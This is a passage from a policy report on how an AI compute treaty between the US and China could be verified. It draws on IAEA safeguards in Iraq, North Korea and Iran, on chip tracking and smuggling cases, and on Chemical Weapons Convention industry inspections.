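The replay would also have to expose the false piece once the inspector had picked it. Chips can produce slightly different results from the same program, because rounding errors depend on the order of operations, so the comparison has to allow small differences. A dishonest host could look for false work that stays within that allowance. Baker and colleagues still list testing for deliberately misleading code and data as an unsolved problem.

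A gap in the record is also harder to repair. If a seal on a plutonium container breaks, inspectors can measure the contents again and fit a new seal, but they can't go back and observe what the chips in a data center did while a recorder was stopped. Short accidental failures wouldn't matter much. If recorders were down for 0.1 percent of the year, about nine hours would go unrecorded, enough for a little over 1 percent of a threshold run at a 100,000-chip site. An outage of several weeks would be enough for the whole run.

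For this reason, Ansari argues that AI hardware should meet the IAEA's standard of reliably revealing tampering, but need not make tampering physically impossible. The agreement could treat a disabled device as a violation in its own right. This would deter tampering only if the other party is prepared to respond. Iran openly removed IAEA cameras in 2022, and the inspectors knew at once.

### Who would operate the instruments

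Rivals have rarely used remote monitoring on each other. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (June 2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties in the database of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. They found that institutional inspectors, such as those of the IAEA, use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other, and that bilateral treaties rely on the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time. Even the American and Soviet teams that continuously monitored missile plants lived beside the gates.

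Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty should have its own inspectorate, which would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of computing, with site visits as a backstop. The example agreement has only two parties, so it would have to depart from usual practice, either by creating a joint body to run the instruments or by letting each side monitor the other remotely.

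Most of the IAEA's cameras watch civilian plants, where the secrets are mainly commercial, while bilateral treaties have dealt with weapons and military bases. The difference in past practice therefore doesn't prove that rivals are incapable of remote monitoring. A large data center can serve companies and armed forces on the same chips, so its host might refuse, on military grounds, the kind of instrument that is routine at civilian reactors.

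## How do inspectors find facilities that nobody declared?

Accountancy, seals and cameras all depend on the host's list of facilities. In 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's list had left out a great deal.

### Iraq's other buildings

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad to check the fuel of its reactors. In neighboring buildings that Iraq had not declared, its scientists were learning to enrich uranium for a bomb. Their main method used large electromagnets to separate the uranium-235 that a bomb needs, and Iraq was building a production plant for it at Tarmiya, north of the capital. Inspectors uncovered the program only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the United Nations Security Council gave them powers far beyond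 the IAEA's usual ones.

The accounts of declared material were not the weak point. Iraq planned to divert safeguarded material but never carried out the plan, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023).

Safeguards missed the rest because states had negotiated them that way. Under the standard agreement of the early 1970s, inspectors tested whether a declaration was correct but hardly tested whether it was complete. Experts have offered several explanations, though Baker notes that they usually give little evidence. In these accounts, negotiators expected national intelligence services to find and report secret plants. They also thought that few states could carry out every stage of bomb-making alone, that governments would never let inspectors roam, and that the IAEA had no good way to find a hidden plant.

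The agreement did allow "special inspections" at other locations. In practice, the IAEA considered one only when it already had credible evidence of a violation, so it could rarely use them to look for that evidence. Libya, Syria and Iran also built secret facilities under agreements of this kind, and the IAEA failed to notice them.

### Old plutonium in North Korea

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, once, in 1990. Inspectors tested the claim by taking samples at the plant and working out how old the plutonium was.

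The method relies on plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separating plutonium from spent fuel leaves the americium behind, so any americium in a sample has formed since the separation. About 5 percent of the plutonium-241 has decayed after one year, and about 14 percent after three. The North Korean samples pointed to separations in several different years, so the country had probably produced more plutonium than it admitted.

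American intelligence then directed the IAEA to two sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste. The IAEA demanded a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the NPT.

The refusal mattered in itself because the IAEA can report a state to the Security Council when it can't verify compliance, even without proof of a bomb program. Baker adds that in practice the agency usually waits for clearer evidence of a serious violation. In this case it did report the refusal, and other governments had 13 years of warning before North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006 but failed to prevent it.

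### What the Additional Protocol added

In 1997, the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a template for a second agreement that each state concludes on top of the first.

States with a Protocol declare much more. They report uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, and all the buildings on the site of a nuclear facility. The last requirement would have covered the neighboring buildings in Iraq. States also report exports of listed nuclear equipment, and confirm imports if the IAEA asks. If one state reports selling parts for an enrichment plant and the buyer has declared no such plant, the agency has a reason to investigate.

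Inspectors can visit the newly declared places through what the Protocol calls complementary access. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also ask to take samples at any other location in the country. If the state can't let them in, it must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy them at an adjacent place or by other means. But the agency may not check the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so most visits need a particular reason. Mayhew and colleagues note that inspectors also get multi-entry visas under the Protocol. Otherwise a visa application could warn the host of a visit.

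Environmental sampling made these visits much more valuable. Work with uranium or plutonium sheds tiny particles, which settle on walls, floors and equipment, and cleaning rarely removes all of them. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send them to specialized laboratories. A uranium oxide particle one thousandth of a millimeter across contains roughly ten billion atoms, enough for a laboratory to measure its proportion of uranium-235. In natural uranium that proportion is 0.7 percent, so a particle with 20 percent must have come from enriched material. In Iran, for example, inspectors used sampling to find processed uranium at three places the country had not declared.

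The IAEA also began to evaluate each state as a whole. A group of staff compares the state's declarations with inspection results, satellite images, trade data and scientific publications. To estimate how long each route to a bomb would take, the agency uses a model of an undeclared plant. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped define the model's standard processing times. By mid-2025 the agency had applied its latest method to 45 states. In almost all of them, the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell, according to the IAEA.

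A state has to accept the Protocol separately, and many have been slow to do so. At the end of June 2025, 144 states had one in force and another 47 with safeguards agreements did not. Without a Protocol, the IAEA concludes only that a state's *declared* nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. To conclude that *all* of it did, the agency needs a Protocol in force and must find no sign of undeclared material or activities, which can take years. Baker found that for 2021 the agency was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states that had both a safeguards agreement and a Protocol. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion for a further 13 states, which have little or no nuclear material and an outdated exemption from most checks.

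### How good is the record?

The IAEA has seldom found the first clue itself. Baker identifies four states where it investigated undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from national intelligence services. In Iraq, its powers came from the country's military defeat. Hardly any of these states had an Additional Protocol in force, so the cases mostly show the limits of the older system. But the Protocol does much more to help inspectors follow up a suspicion than to replace spies and satellites.

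Baker nevertheless concluded in 2023 that the strongest widely used system for each type of nuclear treaty had "zero known major failures". For the NPT, that system is a safeguards agreement with a Protocol. The claim rests on very few attempts to cheat. By a count that Baker cites, seven states without nuclear weapons pursued them while belonging to the NPT, but only Iran is known to have done so while applying a Protocol. Inspectors detected some undeclared activity there, but a system that caught only half of all secret programs would still have a 50% chance of catching a single one. A state that plans to cheat can also avoid the test by never accepting a Protocol. Baker acknowledges this, calling the Protocols "nearly untested" against secret weapons work.

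Iran stopped applying its Protocol in 2021, so its later conduct doesn't settle whether the Protocol works. No failure is known elsewhere, but that is only weak evidence, since a successfully hidden plant would remain unknown. Baker argues that such secrets tend to come out, because governments that build a bomb usually want their rivals to know, and new leaders sometimes expose what old ones hid. This argument is weaker for AI, because a government could use a secret model for research or hacking without announcing it.

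### Tracing chips from the factory

The example agreement would require inspectors to find any undeclared site with more than 10,000 high-end chips. They would have one large advantage over the IAEA, because no state can make leading AI chips in a secret workshop. The most advanced chips come from a handful of factories, where inspectors could count them before they ship. Uranium, by contrast, is mined in many countries, and Iraq could build much of its enrichment equipment at home.

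Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking all new chips from fabrication to installation would be enough to keep them out of hidden sites. If tracking failed, governments could still halt production. They argue that a secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today because it would be too large and complex. For a US–China agreement, the tracking would also have to cover China's own chip factories, whose records the US government can't currently see.

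The chips already in circulation are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify many of these owners, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A million chips as fast as Nvidia's H100 could fill 100 sites at the threshold of the example agreement. Together, the chips would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about three days.

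A chip's owner may be known even when its location isn't. Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only about 15 percent of the chips, although it looked just for large facilities.

### How chips leave the records

Smuggling prosecutions show how chips can disappear after a legitimate sale. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with diverting servers to Chinese buyers. The details that follow are allegations.

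According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and falsely claimed to be the final user. A logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Servers worth at least $510 million went there in a few weeks of April and May 2025. If each eight-chip server cost $400,000 (an assumed round price), those servers held about 10,000 chips, enough for a site at the threshold.

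The men also prepared for inspections by filling warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, physical copies that didn't work. Before a visit by the US Commerce Department, one of the defendants and a broker used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers, then moved them to the dummies. Surveillance cameras recorded them.

In December 2026, prosecutors added a Chinese national, Shuwei Shao, to the case and linked it to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia had already stopped supplying Megaspeed for refusing to open some boxes (Forlini, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*, 2026). As in North Korea, the refusal was informative even though nobody saw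 what was inside.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that month that he believed smuggling was happening. He said it was hard to control because it probably involved the "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). This is plausible because Nvidia sells some chips through a few large distributors, who pass them to many small resellers around the world.

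### Checks on exported chips

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. The table groups them into eight.

| Check | What it involves | Rated effectiveness | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Following a sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records | Low | Relatively established |
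| On-site inspection | Comparing serial numbers in the building with the records | High | Established |
| Video inspection | Viewing the data center remotely, sometimes with an auditor directing the camera | Medium | Relatively established |
| Random return requests | Asking the owner to send back particular chips at short notice | High | New |
| Delay-based location | Timing a chip's replies to servers in known places | High | New |
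| Customer checks | Looking for hidden owners before a sale, and auditing how well sellers do this | Medium | Established or relatively established |
| Business cross-checks | Comparing the declared use with the buyer's line of business | Low | Relatively established |
| Cloud audits | Checking how much computing capacity a cloud company gives each customer | Medium | New |

Documents score low because people can forge them or hide behind shell companies. Existing US export records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, but not how many it still has. Customer checks can stop a suspicious sale but don't track where the chips go afterwards. A host could stage a video inspection or fake the footage with AI.

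On-site inspections score high, although the dummy servers were built to defeat them. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the machines work, check the stickers for tampering, and verify their hosts' identities. In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

Requests to return chips would be harder to cheat on, since the manufacturer could test the chips it received. If a buyer had diverted a tenth of its chips, a request for 29 chosen at random would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one diverted chip.

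The delay method depends on the speed of light. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, and Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a round trip between them takes at least 26 milliseconds. A chip in Singapore can reply to a server there in a few milliseconds. The chip signs its answer, so another chip can't reply for it. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't speed it up. The method works only once a chip is running and connected, so it is of little use during shipping and storage.

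These ratings concern companies that evade American export rules, often without the help of the country where they operate. Under the example agreement, the host government might be the one hiding the site. It could disconnect its chips from the timing servers, or run them in a second building across the city from the declared one, where the delay would be almost the same. Even so, if a registered chip stopped responding, inspectors would have its serial number, its last known location and an owner to question.

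### Power and people

A hidden site also needs electricity. At the threshold, it would draw about 10 megawatts day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that only 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, though this is probably an undercount. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories have similarly steady demand, so investigators would have to rule them out.

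The host also controls power records. An American inspector would depend on state-owned Chinese grid companies, and a site with its own generators might not appear in their records. Inspectors can use satellites to look for large cooling equipment without anyone's permission, but a host can disguise a building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

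A secret is harder to keep when many people know it. A large site needs builders, electricians, technicians and researchers, and any of them might talk. Some proposals would protect whistleblowers or monitor where AI researchers work. A halt in publications can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that the United States was probably working on a bomb.

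A US–China agreement would be better placed than the IAEA in one respect, because each party has its own large intelligence service and wouldn't have to wait for tips. But each would find it difficult to show secret sources to a rival, and other governments might dismiss its accusations as propaganda. Baker suggests that IAEA investigations help because their findings have an international credibility that intelligence agencies lack. An AI agreement would similarly need inspectors with the right to visit suspected sites.

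### Nothing to swab

An inspector who reached a suspected data center could not detect past training by wiping surfaces with a cotton cloth, as nuclear inspectors do to find traces of nuclear material, because computation leaves no particles behind. Once a training run is over, the operator can copy the weights elsewhere and erase the drives, and the chips look the same as if they had been used for weather forecasting.

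A tamper-evident log on each chip could substitute for environmental sampling, and Baker gives such a log as an example of a mechanism that would help verification. But the log would have to be in place before the violation, whereas sampling needs no such preparation because a nuclear plant contaminates itself whether or not its owner cooperates. Chips sold before an agreement would have no approved log, and a host could hide those chips most easily.

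The site rule in the example agreement partly makes up for this. If inspectors find 12,000 undeclared high-end chips in a building, they have found a violation, even if they don't know what the chips were doing. But they have to arrive while the chips are still there. At eight chips to a server, 12,000 chips fit in 1,500 servers, which a host could start loading onto trucks as soon as it learned of a visit. Even 24 hours' notice might be too long. The inspectors would then find an empty hall with heavy power cables and cooling pipes, and the host could say the chips had never arrived.

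## What did continuous monitoring achieve in Iran, and how was it lost?

Iran has twice built a uranium enrichment plant in secret. An exiled opposition group revealed the first, at Natanz, in 2002, and Western governments exposed the second, at Fordow, in 2009. In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The monitoring rules in this deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), would have made a third secret plant very hard to equip and supply.

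### From the mine to the centrifuge

The deal, which the UN Security Council (2015) endorsed, limited Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges at Natanz for ten years. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium only at Natanz and only to 3.67 percent uranium-235, a level suitable for power reactors. It could keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access beyond declared plants. The deal added measures that no other country had accepted.

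| Measure | What it let inspectors or other governments do | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Online enrichment monitors and electronic seals | Follow enrichment levels and stored centrifuges between visits | 15 years or longer |
| Access to Natanz | Visit daily if they wished | 15 years |
| Surveillance of centrifuge production | Count every rotor tube and watch the machines that make them | 20 years |
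| Tracking of uranium concentrate | Follow all of it from mill or port to the conversion plant | 25 years |
| Procurement channel | Approve or refuse nuclear-related sales to Iran | 10 years |
| Deadline for access disputes | Settle a request to visit a suspected site within 24 days | 15 years |

An online enrichment monitor sits on a pipe inside the plant. One detector counts the gamma rays that uranium-235 emits, while other sensors measure the pressure and temperature of the gas, which show the total amount of uranium in the pipe. Dividing the amount of uranium-235 by the total gives the enrichment level. Previously, inspectors took samples of the gas and waited for a laboratory to analyze them.

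The measures on mining and manufacturing addressed the risk of hidden enrichment plants. Such a plant needs uranium and centrifuges, and every centrifuge needs a rotor, the tube that spins. If inspectors have counted all the uranium and rotors, a host can't quietly divert either, so it has to build a second supply chain in secret. Suppose, as an invented example, that outsiders have a 30 percent chance of finding any one hidden facility. A host that hides only an enrichment plant will probably succeed. If it must also hide a mine, a conversion plant and a rotor factory, and the chances are independent, the chance that outsiders find at least one of the four rises to 76 percent.

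The deadline for disputes was more controversial. If the IAEA suspected an undeclared site, it first asked Iran for an explanation, and this stage had no time limit. Once the IAEA requested access, it and Iran had 14 days to agree. A commission of the eight parties then had seven days to advise on a solution, by a vote of at least five members, and Iran had three days to carry it out. The United States and its European partners together had five votes, so Russia and China could not block a decision.

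Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* contrasts this procedure with the "anytime/anywhere" access that an earlier outline of the deal had seemed to promise. NIAC's *Verification Under the Iran Deal*, from an Iranian-American group that supported the agreement, replies that nobody can remove all traces of nuclear material in 24 days. That argument works for uranium and plutonium, but not for weapons work that uses neither, such as computer simulations. It would not work for AI either, because in 24 days a site with 100,000 chips could complete more than four-fifths of a training run at the threshold of the example agreement, or the host could empty the building.

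The measures worked while all of them were in force. Until mid-2019, the IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was within the main limits. Iran then began to exceed them openly, and inspectors measured each step.

### How the monitoring came apart

The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and brought back its sanctions. Iran had stated in the deal's text that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments. It waited about a year before exceeding the limits on its uranium stock and enrichment level, and at first it did not restrict the monitoring.

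On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped carrying out the rest of the deal. Inspectors lost their access to the centrifuge workshops and their right under the Protocol to visit undeclared locations. Iran also stopped applying a rule called modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to report a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. The older version of the rule normally required the design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. According to the IAEA, Iran had no right to drop the newer rule on its own, and no other state with significant nuclear activities and a comparable agreement has done so.

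For over a year, cameras in the workshops kept recording, but Iran held the recordings and promised to release them only if the sanctions ended. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticized it, Iran removed 27 cameras and the online enrichment monitor at Natanz, and it never handed over the recordings.

Iran still had its ordinary safeguards agreement, so inspectors continued to measure its declared uranium. By June 2025 Iran had almost 9,900 kg of enriched uranium, nearly fifty times what the deal allowed. The stock included 440.9 kg enriched to 60 percent, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of that. But they could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had made.

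On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in noncompliance with its safeguards agreement. The finding concerned an older dispute about uranium traces at places Iran had never declared. Western officials suspect the traces come from a secret weapons program that ended in 2003, while Iran denies seeking nuclear weapons, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Also on 12 June, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit the next day.

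Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day, 13 June, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA canceled the visit and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. In July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections after the attacks. On the 28th, earlier UN sanctions resolutions came back into effect through the nuclear deal's "snapback" clause, which was due to expire three weeks later. The clause let a party to the deal restore the sanctions, and Russia and China could not veto this. Iran regards the restored resolutions as void. It ended the Cairo agreement in November, after the IAEA's board asked for regular reports on Iran's compliance with them.

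Even so, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that by late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once since the bombing, except for a power plant in the early stages of construction. They had not yet visited any of the damaged facilities.

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped. In June, the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war, and IAEA head Rafael Grossi expected inspections to go ahead (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). They resumed only at the Bushehr power plant, and fighting had broken out again by September. That month, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China voted against, and their vetoes make new sanctions unlikely, according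 to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In late November, Bushehr was still the only site inspectors had visited since the war began.

### Rebuilding a baseline

No inspector has verified the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent since the bombing, although the IAEA aims to verify such material every month. The figure is an estimate for 13 June 2025, based on Iran's reports, earlier inspections and the plants' operating records. That amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

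Some of it was in tunnels at Isfahan. In commercial satellite images, the IAEA has seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance, but it can't tell what the vehicles were doing. Diplomats believe the new enrichment plant is in the same tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

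If inspectors return, they will have to establish a new baseline, a verified account of what Iran has and where. For the uranium, they can compare what they find with the June 2025 estimate of 440.9 kg. If they find 400 kg, the missing 40.9 kg would contain about 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost one significant quantity. Iran might say that the bombs had buried or scattered it. To check, inspectors would have to dig through collapsed tunnels and measure contaminated rubble, and their measurements would probably be too rough to rule out a diversion.

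The centrifuges are harder to account for, because the last reliable count dates from early 2021. Iran could supply production records, and inspectors could compare them with purchases of materials, the machines they find and what workers tell them. But Iran made those records while production was unmonitored. If it built 500 extra centrifuges and left both the machines and their materials out of the records, the records would still balance. Inspectors also have no earlier observations of the new Isfahan plant to use for comparison.

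The damage also affects the IAEA's conclusions about the country as a whole. The agency's board noted in June 2026 that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the declared material it had been unable to verify. Other governments therefore no longer have the ordinary assurance they rely on from the agency, though this doesn't mean Iran has diverted any material.

### Access under military threat

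Iran argues that attacks on its facilities have made normal inspections impossible. In February 2026, before the second war, it told the IAEA that such inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that removing the threats would create the conditions for more cooperation. In November it said that even discussions about monitoring couldn't proceed while the US president was threatening new strikes on its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also worries about leaks, because the United States has offered up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program. President Masoud Pezeshkian has said that Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

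The IAEA replies that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran can't make cooperation conditional on the end of perceived threats. Grossi has also condemned attacks on nuclear facilities under any circumstances, so the agency accepts part of Iran's complaint but not as grounds for withholding cooperation. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and say that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from reaching the damaged sites (Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the referral to the Security Council had no legal basis.

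Iran's foreign ministry blames the attacks for what others call noncompliance, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). That argument is weak because the board made its finding the day before the first attack, about conduct going back to 2019. Iran's security concern is more serious. The report that the IAEA wants would have to state how much enriched uranium survived and where it is, which is what an attacker would most like to know. The United States, one of the governments pressing Iran, has already bombed the sites.

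The IAEA has suggested "technical and gradual measures". In February 2026, for example, it offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design documents in Tehran before visiting the plant. Such steps would rebuild some knowledge without requiring Iran to reveal everything at once, but Iran has so far not taken up the offer.

### What a gap would cost an AI agreement

Suppose the example agreement broke down for 17 months, about as long as the IAEA had been unable to verify Iran's uranium by November 2026, and the two governments then revived it. Inspectors could rebuild the chip register fairly quickly by recounting the chips and asking what had happened to any missing ones.

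The inspectors would have much more trouble finding out what the chips had done. A single site with 100,000 chips could complete nearly 18 runs at the threshold in that time. The host might declare three and describe the rest as serving customers. Unless someone had recorded the computations, they would have only the host's own logs.

The inspectors could at least set an upper limit on the computing done during the gap. If the site had the same chips throughout, it could have performed at most about 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations at the speed assumed in the example agreement. Adding up the limits for all known sites would give a limit for the country, though chips hidden during the gap would raise it. That would help the other government prepare for the worst case, but it would not show which models exist or what they can do.

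Inspectors also could not recover a model as they might recover uranium. If they found all of Iran's missing uranium, they could seal it or have it diluted. But copies of a model from an undeclared training run could be anywhere, and the armed forces might already be using one.

### Keeping the records in escrow

The best protection would be instruments that keep recording during a political crisis, with a third party holding the records in escrow until both sides agree to release them. Iran's camera recordings were a crude version of this. The arrangement failed because Iran kept the recordings itself and could withhold them without further penalty.

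An AI agreement could do better without sending secret data abroad. Each instrument would store its full record at the site, encrypted so that neither government could read it alone. Every minute it would also send the escrow holder a fingerprint, a short code computed from the record. Any later change to the record would produce a different code. A year of 32-byte fingerprints would total about 17 megabytes, so even a rigged device that sent stolen data in place of every fingerprint would need more than 100,000 years to leak a 2-terabyte model.

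If the agreement resumed, the host would hand over the records and inspectors would check them against the fingerprints. They could then pick pieces at random and rerun them, as they would have done without the interruption. Because the example agreement bans no training runs, a late but complete account would give the other side nearly everything it was owed except timely warning.

A host could still disconnect the instruments, and the fingerprints would show only when the record stopped. It could also keep the instruments running and later destroy the records, or lose them in an attack, so a second encrypted copy would have to be kept elsewhere. Escrow would not cover chips that never had an instrument attached. But it could make a refusal much more informative, because a host that had the records and had already proved they existed would find it difficult to blame their absence on the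 crisis.

### Declared sites as targets

After the attacks on Iran, other governments can conclude that opening a site to inspectors won't protect it, and better records can't solve that problem. The IAEA assesses that the June 2025 attacks affected eight of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, and Iran says the new Isfahan plant was a ninth (IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026)). The attacks don't show that inspectors supplied the targets. Israel and the United States had their own intelligence, and Western agencies knew about Fordow before Iran declared it.

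That changes what a host wants to declare. Iran began digging a new tunnel complex in a mountain near Natanz in 2020, after an explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly hall. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* identifies the complex as a possible place to rebuild the centrifuge program. A plant deep underground is harder to bomb and, if inspectors can't get in, harder to monitor from outside.

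The example agreement would require each government to list its largest collections of AI chips. The list would reveal little about the very largest sites, since a building that draws 100 megawatts is hard to hide from satellites. It would reveal more about smaller sites and about which buildings matter most to the armed forces. A government that feared attack could divide its chips among sites of 9,000 each, just below the threshold, or move some underground and declare nothing. Only the first response would be legal, but both would leave inspectors knowing less.

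Washington and Beijing have more reason for restraint than Iran's attackers did, because each could answer a strike with nuclear weapons. But sabotage and cyberattacks are easier to deny, and a precise list of sites would help an attacker carry out either. To reduce the risk, the agreement could have each government deposit fingerprints of its full list of sites at the start, then disclose individual entries as inspections came due. Neither government could alter its list afterwards, or receive all of the other's locations at once.

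The two governments could also promise not to attack declared sites. India and Pakistan signed a broader pledge in 1988, which covers each other's nuclear facilities, listed or not, and they have exchanged lists every January since 1992. An AI pledge limited to declared sites would give each government a reason to declare the sites it hosts.

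## Are chemical industry inspections a better model for AI companies?

Most large data centers belong to companies with ordinary customers, as do most of the factories that inspectors visit under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, sends small teams to plants that make products such as pesticides, dyes and plastics. These inspections are routine and imply no accusation. Both the United States and China accept them, and in 2024 the OPCW carried out its 500th industry inspection in China, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

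### A ban on purposes and a list of chemicals

The convention treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless somebody makes or holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. The convention therefore allows a waterworks to keep chlorine but bans filling bombs with it.

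Because the ban depends on purpose, it also covers poisons that the negotiators never thought of. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that epibatidine, a toxin from a South American frog, had poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Epibatidine is on none of the treaty's lists. In OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the agency's head replied that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people is banned, whether the chemical came from an animal or a laboratory.

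Inspectors can't check the purpose of every chemical, so the treaty also has three lists, called schedules, which determine who must report and who gets inspected. A fourth tier covers other plants that make organic (carbon-based) chemicals in bulk. These plants are relevant because their equipment is versatile, according to UK government guidance (2016).

| Tier | Example | Declare above, per year | Open to inspection above, per year |
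|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons with little or no other use | Sarin | 100 g at research, medical and drug laboratories | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2: chemicals close to weapons, with limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, for inks or mustard gas | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, for plastics or as a choking gas | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
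| Other organic-chemical plants | Many pesticide and drug factories | 200 tonnes in all, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The Schedule 2 figures are in the treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. They apply to plants that produce, process or consume a chemical. *Thresholds*, from India's national authority (NACWC), lists the inspection thresholds for the two lower tiers.

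The ban also covers chemicals that aren't on the lists, but routine inspections can miss them. A laboratory that makes a few grams of epibatidine to poison someone breaks the law, but the amount is far below every threshold for an unlisted chemical, so no routine inspector would ever go there.

### One inspection from selection to report

The treaty binds states, so a company whose factory turns 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year into ink, for example, reports to its own government through an office called the national authority. In Britain this office is part of the energy ministry. The national authority passes the company's declaration to the OPCW within 90 days of the year's end. It also sends the company's plans for the next year at least 60 days before that year begins. If the company later adds an activity to its plans, the national authority must tell the OPCW at least five days before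 the activity starts.

OPCW staff then choose which plants to visit. For Schedule 2 they consider how toxic the chemicals are, how much the site stores and can produce, and how easily it could be converted to make weapons. For the two lower tiers they use a weighted random draw. The timing has to be unpredictable, and no Schedule 2 site gets more than two routine visits a year. The OPCW gives the national authority at least 48 hours' notice, and the authority alerts the company and sends officials to escort the team.

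The visit opens with a briefing on the plant, its safety rules and its confidential areas. The Indian authority, NACWC, says this should take no more than three hours. The inspectors then walk through the plant. They can look at delivery and storage areas, feed lines, control equipment, waste handling and the outside of the reaction vessels. They also compare the company's records with its declaration. If the company bought 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol but its ink production accounts for only 14, they ask about the missing tonne. They can take samples to check for listed chemicals that the company hasn't declared.

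The company can withhold commercial secrets unrelated to these questions. After the first visit, the OPCW and the host government usually sign a facility agreement that sets out what inspectors will see. If inspectors ask to enter another part of the site and no such agreement exists, managed-access rules let the host shield unrelated secrets.

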